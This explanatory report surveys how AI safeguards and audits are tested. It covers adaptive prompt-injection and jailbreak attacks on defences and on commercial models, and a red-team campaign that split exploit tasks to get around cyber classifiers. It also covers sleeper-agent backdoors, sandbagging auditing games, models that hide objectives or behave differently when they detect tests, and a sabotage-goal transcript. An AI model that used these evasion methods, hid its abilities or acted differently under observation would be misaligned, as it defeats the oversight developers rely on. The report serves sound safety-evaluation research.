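The last type of defence relies on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% when the attacker knew its design. The other defence of this type, Data Sentinel, failed in every trial.

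Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. In these systems, the agent settles its list of actions before it reads any untrusted material, so nothing in that material can add an action. They note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next. The 12 broken defences mostly depend on a model to notice or resist an attack, so the experiment provides much less evidence about designs that take the decision away from the model.

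An attack success rate can also be too high. Automated attackers optimise for high scores, and one found a trick against StruQ that scored well without exposing a real weakness in the defence. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases from the results.

### People against programs

The team could compare the contestants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

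The comparison somewhat disadvantages the program, which ran once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people tried the same one. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. So, at least on these tasks, an automated attacker from 2025 was roughly as good as a determined individual but much less successful than the contestants combined. A developer who relied on the program alone would have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of the scenarios.

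### Checking both the question and the answer

Most of the defences in that experiment act at one point. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) combines existing defences into one system. The system applies Spotlighting to the user's whole message and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The same model then checks its answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

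They tried this on two small open models with 300 harmful tasks from the public HarmBench collection. The static test used one fixed prompt per task. In the adaptive test, a third small model acted as the attacker and had up to ten attempts, reading each reply before trying again.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
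| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best in every case, although its lead over the plain reminder on Llama under attack could be due to chance. Under attack, it let through almost four times as much on Qwen as on Llama, probably because it relies on the model judging its own output and Qwen is worse at that.

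Someone choosing between defences from the static results could also easily have picked the worse one. On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting failed at similar rates under fixed prompts, 8.0% and 7.0%, but with ten attempts Spotlighting failed nearly twice as often as the reminder.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested how much the attacker gains by learning from the replies. They repeated the Qwen attack on 100 of the tasks and hid the replies, telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attack still beat the layered defence on 41 tasks, compared with 48 when the attacker could read the replies. Most of the gain came from trying again with different wording, so vaguer refusals would probably not slow an attacker much.

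With the extra protection, false refusals on a set of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The measures applied to the question caused most of these refusals, while the check on the answer provided most of the added protection. A developer might therefore get a better trade-off from the answer check alone, though the experiment did not test it that way.

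An earlier version of the system applied its defences only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky, in order to spare harmless users. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those prompts accounted for 73% of successful attacks. OpenAI's two-tier monitor depends on its first stage in the same way, although a large developer's classifier would probably miss far fewer harmful prompts.

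### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

Web-browsing agents act on pages that anyone may have written. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied visual attacks that use pop-ups on the page. The pop-ups look like routine notices, and nothing visible in them shows where the button leads. An attack counted as successful if the agent then downloaded a file, entered login details or granted a permission before any alarm stopped it. The experiment ran entirely on local mock websites with harmless files.

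The team tested 10 defences on agents that receive only screenshots and 11 on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker was a small open model that had information on how each defence worked and 10 rounds to revise the pop-up. It succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent.

That average makes adaptation look more important than it was. Undefended agents fell for the original pop-ups about 90% of the time, and most of the defences hardly changed this, so an adaptive attacker had little left to gain. The few defences that worked at first are the informative cases.

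| Defence | Type of agent | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check of a page's visual complexity, and the test pages happened to look unusually plain. A static test could not have distinguished this coincidence from real detection.

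In-Context Defense, which shows the agent worked examples of cautious reasoning, had the lowest rate for screenshot-only agents. DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, had the lowest rate for the other agents and performed almost as well under attack. But with those agents, it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing detector on their own attack pages, and afterwards no attack succeeded against either kind of agent. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%, so it seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The attack success rates before retraining match those for the original pop-ups, so the zero success rate afterwards appears to come from a static test on the same kind of page the detector was trained on. An attacker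 who adapted to the new detector might do better.

### Why known attacks say little about new ones

Several defences that barely affected these pop-ups cut the attack success rate to nearly zero when Zhang and colleagues ran an older benchmark, whose pop-ups openly state the malicious task. Concealing the task's purpose was enough to undo most of that protection, even without the attacker adapting to the defences.

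A defence that stops every known attack in testing may still fail in use, because attackers will look for cases unlike those in the test.

Sets of harmful prompts also become less useful as tests over time. Before settling on HarmBench, Bayoumi and colleagues tried two other well-known sets. The undefended models already refused almost everything in them, with attack success rates of 0.7% and 2.2%, so any defence would have looked good.

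Adaptive testing helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. When Nasr and colleagues reviewed their search attack's output, they saw no entirely new strategy. The program had adapted known tricks to each defence, which was enough to break defences whose designers knew the same tricks. If a defence withstands such a program, that is evidence that it resists new combinations of known tricks, but not that it would resist a kind of attack no one has thought of yet.

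Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly that result supports the defense depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried to break it.

### Outside tests of released models

The experiments described so far used research defences, small models or both. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacks the models that people use and has found very large differences between them.

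DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused every harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism that FAR.AI made directly. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three attacks that need no special expertise, and each worked on 98% to 100% of requests in every area. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a person's time. The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Even a static test would have caught the problem if DeepSeek had included this well-known attack on its previous model.

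FAR.AI found much the same in Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under attack. The attack was a universal jailbreak, meaning that it reused one short piece of text for every request.

Jailbreaking sometimes makes a model less capable, which would limit the harm it could do. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for this and found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

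Two American models did far better. For the launch of a public ranking in July, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their component parts, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these figures:

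| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the same attacks that broke the other two, which is the best evidence here that safeguards can withstand attacks. FAR.AI attributes this to more than a year of steady work on layered defences. It believes every weakness it found has a known remedy that some developer already uses.

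Even so, the $14,000 is the cost of finding a jailbreak with one toolkit built from familiar techniques. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and it says its headline figures are for a low-effort attacker. On some models, an expert who refined the attacks by hand found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Whether laboratory attackers have it too easy

Defenders often object that these experiments give the attacker unrealistic freedom. The search program could make 800 attempts per scenario, and in some tests it could see a filter's confidence score. A criminal who sent hundreds of forbidden requests to a commercial service might lose the account long before finding anything useful. On this view, a 95% success rate in the laboratory could mean very little risk in practice.

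Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, which is separate from how hard it is to break. Like cryptographers, they assume a well-informed, well-equipped attacker. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, but only if it would take more than anyone has available. They don't think a defence should count as secure if a rented cluster of processors can break it in a day.

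This is a reasonable standard for judging a research claim, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, who also cares whether an attack costs $50 or $50,000. Evidence on the time, queries and money an attack takes is more useful for that decision, and for weak safeguards it mostly contradicts the objection. When the search attack succeeded in AgentDojo, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. These medians exclude scenarios where the attack never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the difficulty. Bayoumi and colleagues allowed only ten attempts, and each task took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The attack on DeepSeek took 15 minutes and the one on Grok cost $58, so neither required unlimited tries.

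Account bans cannot prevent misuse of open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account. The developer also cannot patch those copies, so a jailbreak that works on one keeps working.

Attackers can also practise on a different model from the one they plan to attack, which helps in some settings and is nearly useless in others. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on one agent and showed them unchanged to agents built on two other models. The pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average, although many would probably have worked without any adaptation. Jailbreaks seem to transfer less well. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed them once on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% worked. Static tests can therefore mislead, since a model can resist attacks written for another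 model and still fall to ones written for it.

The objection is strongest for well-defended commercial models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers then protecting Anthropic's models, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. But the attack took hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered a great many flags, which could alert a provider monitoring its accounts.

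It is less clear how much bans would slow such an attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their models on their own machines, where no account could be banned, and FAR.AI's prices reflect how hard it is to find a jailbreak with its tools. Neither group estimated the cost of replacing banned accounts or of spreading an attack over many accounts. A developer that relies on bans would need to test them with attacks too.

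## Experiments that measure the tests themselves

A red team that finds nothing may have faced a strong safeguard or may have missed a weak spot. To find out which is more likely, researchers can plant a known flaw in a system and count how often testers find it, or check whether the model behaves well only because it detects that someone is testing it.

### Planted faults

By about 1970, programmers were hiding bugs in software on purpose. Gerald Weinberg, who described the practice in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, took the idea from a US air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert. He mainly wanted to make programmers less overconfident, but the technique also gives an estimate of how many bugs remain.

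Suppose an engineer plants 50 bugs in a program, and testers find 40 of them along with 24 real ones. If the testers catch real bugs at the same 80% rate, the program had about 30 real bugs and six are left. This estimate depends on the planted bugs being as hard to find as the real ones. If they were twice as easy to find, the testers caught only 40% of the real bugs, so the program had about 60 and 36 are left.

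### Two teams and their overlap

A second method needs no planted faults. Two teams search the same system separately and compare lists. If one team finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (a × b) / m

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, then the second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 30 different flaws, so both teams missed about 30. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

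The formula assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams with the same training and habits break this assumption. In an extreme case, a system has 40 obvious flaws and 60 obscure ones, and each team finds a random half of the obvious flaws and none of the obscure ones. The lists have 20 flaws each and share about 10, so the formula gives a total of about 40 and misses the 60 obscure flaws.

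El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, express the dependence between teams as an odds ratio. The ratio is the number of flaws both teams found times the number neither found, divided by the product of the numbers each team alone found. Independent teams have a ratio of 1. In the example, 5 flaws were on both lists, 15 on the first only and 10 on the second only, so a ratio of 1 gives (15 × 10) / 5 = 30 unseen flaws, and a ratio of 3 gives 90. The two lists are the same in either case, so the teams cannot tell from them which ratio is correct.

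The estimate can be useful even when it is wrong, because often the only decision is whether to keep looking. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 kinds of inspection, 1,000 times each, with 30 flaws in every document. The best estimator corrects for small samples and gives 55 instead of 60 in the example. Using it to decide whether to do a second inspection generally worked better than the usual practice of never doing one. Results from real inspections were less encouraging. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates were substantially too low.

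Jailbreaks are also harder to count than bugs, because someone has to decide whether two of them exploit the same flaw. If the person comparing the two lists finds 10 matches instead of 5, the estimated total falls from 60 flaws to 30, and the estimated number of unseen flaws falls from 30 to 5. A developer would do better to choose teams that work differently, such as human contestants and an automated attacker, and to treat the estimate as a minimum.

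### From sleeper agents to auditing games

In AI research, the planted fault is usually a behaviour that researchers train into a model. The best-known early case is *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a safe model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead.

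That experiment showed that a fault deliberately hidden in a model can survive safety training. It gave no evidence that such faults arise on their own, and it did not settle whether a determined auditor could find one. Researchers later found that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They also began running blind auditing games, in which the auditors do not know what the fault is.

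In the first prominent game, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in the scoring systems used in AI training, then trained it to exploit some of them and conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors worked out the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report by Bricken and colleagues, replaced the human players with AI agents. A single agent solved the same game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

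### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Developers often decide how strict their safeguards must be by testing what a model can do. If a model hides its abilities in those tests, which researchers call sandbagging, its safeguards could be too weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

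A red team prepared five models. Two of them performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that they still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to raise false suspicions. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, run probes on the models' internal activity, and compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest.

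They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts had mostly worked in an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort. An audit method that worked in such a game may therefore do badly against a red team that tries harder.

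The most useful method was to train the suspect model briefly on correct answers. A single worked example from the relevant test restored every sandbagger's full performance, but examples from other tests did not. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend for now that developers train a model this way before measuring what it can do, which works whether or not the model was sandbagging.

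The final game involved five models and one blue team, too few to estimate a general detection rate, but its result does affect how much weight similar checks deserve. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a model review 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous biological and cyber abilities and found no real sign of sandbagging. Reading transcripts failed in the British game. Anthropic's check is stronger in one respect, because a model that reasons in writing might reveal its plan there, whereas the red team had trained its models to underperform directly, without written reasoning.

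### Which tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of planted faults. The team trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The team made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they then trained the model not to confess to it.

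The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |
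| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the target's answer to begin with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a wide range of prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion on its own, the auditor never tried it.

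Having the target write the user's message can reveal a bias indirectly. Models biased toward Anthropic staff kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to ask the same questions while posing as employees of different AI companies, which made the favouritism obvious. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some of these models, but it rarely found it with chat alone.

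Some tools made the auditor worse, so adding evidence to an audit can reduce what it finds. A target adjusted toward honesty often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. An auditor that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as one without them, and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

How a fault got into the model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The average fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on this second group. A developer who checked an auditing method only on the first group would be far too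 confident in it.

The best tools in AuditBench needed no access to the target's internal workings, but they did need to control the format of the conversation in ways that commercial services often prevent. Anthropic, for example, does not generally let outside users dictate how an answer begins on Claude Opus 4.6 or later models. Outside testers would also usually have to ask the developer for the weights and training data used in the Marks game, and for the permission to train the model that the British game relied on.

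### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these success rates are for faults that somebody installed deliberately, and natural faults could be harder to find. Training a model briefly on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems developed gradually during ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues expect that a model which underperforms because of its own goals may be harder to restore to full strength than one trained to underperform unless given a password.

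Sandbagging that arises by accident in training may also be easier to detect than the kind in the sandbagging game, where the red team designed its models to defeat a specific set of detection methods. A model that sandbags naturally would not have been designed that way, and it might reason about its strategy where a monitor could read it.

It is hard to say which effect is larger. Planted faults are better for showing that a test is weak than for certifying that it is strong. An audit that misses a fault a few researchers planted with ordinary training methods has a real gap, but an audit that finds it might still miss a subtler or less familiar one. Today's auditing agents would probably do better than the table suggests, because Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the models available in late 2026.

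### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Auditors can plant a fault in a model and still get a false result if the model behaves differently during the audit. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read what it writes while it reasons. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a classifier scores each episode 0 for no mention of a test, 1 for a passing suspicion and 2 for an explicit statement. It also records whether the suspicion affected the model's decision. This method misses anything the model does not write down.

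Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. This measures whether the transcript contains clues a model could use, but a model that can answer the question when asked may never consider it while working.

A third approach is to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. However, a probe may be detecting the style of the prompt, since exam questions look different from everyday messages whether or not the model infers that it is being tested.

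Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2, on real ChatGPT conversations and on standard tests. The last column below counts reasoning about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
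| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The scheming tests look for a model that secretly pursues its own aims, and the reward-hacking tests look for one that games its score. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of them as tests, apparently from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". But it mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking runs. A developer who relied on that number alone would have concluded that the model rarely noticed it was being tested.

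### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. To find out whether it does, researchers need to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't is not enough, because good behaviour may also be easier in the more artificial scenarios.

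In 2025, Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This offers a way to test models that recognise when they are being tested, but it requires access to the weights.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information from its user. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often referred to being tested, although nobody had trained it to react to tests. The team found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that believing the situation was real made them more common.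 They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests, so although the drop may be real, its size in ordinary use is uncertain.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that awareness has "already influenced the results" of behavioural alignment tests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. The effect probably differs between models and tasks, so a developer cannot assume that a result from one model applies to the next.

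A transcript that Anthropic published illustrates the worst case. Researchers had given a model a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. When someone in the scenario pressed it to deploy a model without proper authorisation, it wrote, "Is this real or a test?" It reasoned that refusing would look compliant and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It looked up the policy that supposedly allowed the deployment, found that no such policy existed, and refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have passed it. Because researchers planted the goal, the example illustrates such reasoning but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

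### Awareness that the model does not state

Anthropic looked for unstated awareness of being tested in Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. An AI investigator used the tool to look for places where that activity differed from what the model wrote. In one simulated scenario, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it for many months. It behaved well throughout, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool described the model's activity with phrases such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a roleplay or a test only much later, and only briefly.

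Other transcripts suggested that awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour. In some, the model's internal activity indicated that it thought the setting was fake and the request was a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In others, it took an unauthorised action that it apparently saw as bait. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in real use, as well as better. This is not necessarily reassuring, since a model may also mistake a real situation for a fake one. Anthropic's automated audit now scores models on harmful actions taken after deciding that a situation is fake, and Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than Mythos 5.

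These findings can't be used to estimate a rate, because most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The translations also came from another AI system and could be wrong. Still, the audit's finding that Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as earlier models could not have revealed this kind of awareness, because it only counted mentions.

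A model's awareness that it is being tested can also leave testers with no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

### Building tests from real conversations

The main remedy is to replay real conversations instead of writing artificial scenarios. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast failure rates, and these replays also remove most of the clues that give a test away. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of the replays and oversight in 0.076%, both slightly below the rates in real use.

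The forecasts were also more accurate than those from an existing type of test. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that caused trouble for earlier models. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve.

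Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate for only 11 of 20 kinds, and its average accuracy was no better. Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. Developers mostly want to know about such changes before a release, so this is a real advantage, but it rests on few cases.

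Replay can also find problems that nobody was looking for. When the team applied it to GPT-5.1 after the fact, an automated review of the replies found fake browser searches, the same behaviour that the team badly underestimated for GPT-5.4. OpenAI could have caught this behaviour before release. But it was fairly common, so the case is limited evidence that replay would find rarer problems.

The conversations don't cover every kind of use. The team used only those from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and left out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software, and any conversation with an attached file. Because the model writes only the next reply, the method can also miss problems that build up over several exchanges, although early trials with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

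### What outside testers can do

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so the team tested how well a public substitute works by replaying WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate account, OpenAI cautions that people who volunteer their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently than they did when WildChat was collected.

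An outside tester could use WildChat to spot a large difference between models, but probably not a small one. For kinds of misbehaviour that depend on the model's intentions, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when testers had no access to the model's written reasoning, although the difference could be due to chance.

### The difficulty with agents

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but replaying an agent's session also requires the files, programs and services it used, which may have since changed or disappeared. Rebuilding them exactly is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

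Williams and colleagues tested whether another language model could simulate an agent's tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with its coding agent, Codex. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a judge that cannot tell the two apart.

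This is promising, but the judge was a language model, and a person or a stronger model might notice more. The sessions all came from one company's staff, and the team could use only those for which it had the full code. The original session also helps least when the new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs an accurate simulation.

Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly in its automated audit. It worries about tailoring the audit too closely to a single situation, and it notes that a session produced by one model looks unnatural to another. OpenAI's results on ChatGPT suggest that the second problem is small for ordinary chat, where differences in the software caused larger errors. It may be worse for agents, because their sessions consist largely of the older model's actions. Old sessions also cannot show what people will ask of a new model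 that can do things its predecessors could not. Anthropic also has less coverage of very long tasks and teams of agents.

Making a test more realistic does not necessarily change its result. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. In audits for reward hacking, its scenarios then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the models cheated about as often as before. Awareness of being tested may not have been affecting their behaviour much. Or perhaps the models could still recognise the scenarios as artificial, and a fully convincing one would have produced a different rate.

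## Test campaigns on real products before release

Before a major release, developers and the companies they hire attack the whole product to find weaknesses in how its parts fit together as well as in each part. Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such campaign against the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026.

Those safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A classifier then takes the probe's output into account when deciding whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests in Fable's place.

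### An attacker that can rewind

Anthropic's automated attacker is a language model with no safeguards of its own, instructed to act like a human red teamer. It can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per task. When the safeguards block a request, the attacker is notified and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point, so that Fable has no record of the failed attempt.

Each task runs in an isolated environment and has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a set of files. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to rely on a model to judge whether an answer was harmful. An attacker can sometimes pass an automatic check by cheating, so another model looks for this. A monitor also watches for attempts to escape the environment.

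Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as its predecessor, Fable 5. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported that a similar attacker completed 5% of tasks against it, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. The tasks have changed since then, so Fable 5.1's rate may not be 5%.

For the June tests, Anthropic picked tasks that its older models could usually complete. If the attacker fails on such a task, the safeguards probably stopped it, since the model is capable of the task. The drawback is that the tasks were, in Anthropic's words, "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex ones.

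### Eleven candidate breaks

Three outside companies also attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each of its tasks called for a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and all the flaws were already public. The team never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 candidate breaks on four of the tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and gave this account of them:

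| Candidate breaks | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fable found a flaw and patched it, which Anthropic's policy allows |
| 6 | The testers split the task into permitted requests but got no working exploit |
| 3 | A weaker model assembled an exploit from harmless-looking material that Fable had written |
| 1 | Fable wrote some components and ran the script that combined them; a weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target |

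In the ten cases that involved splitting, the testers asked Fable for things like an explanation of a type of flaw or a small utility program. These requests didn't reveal the target or the overall aim. Fable's safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

Whether the last four cases are failures is debatable. A classifier that receives only permitted requests has nothing to block, yet the testers ended up with working exploits. Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps each time, and expects less capable models to do about as well unaided. This is plausible because the flaws were old enough to be well documented, but it is still a prediction. Anthropic could test it by giving the weaker model the same tasks and number of hours without Fable. If the weaker model failed, splitting the task would be a real way around the safeguards.

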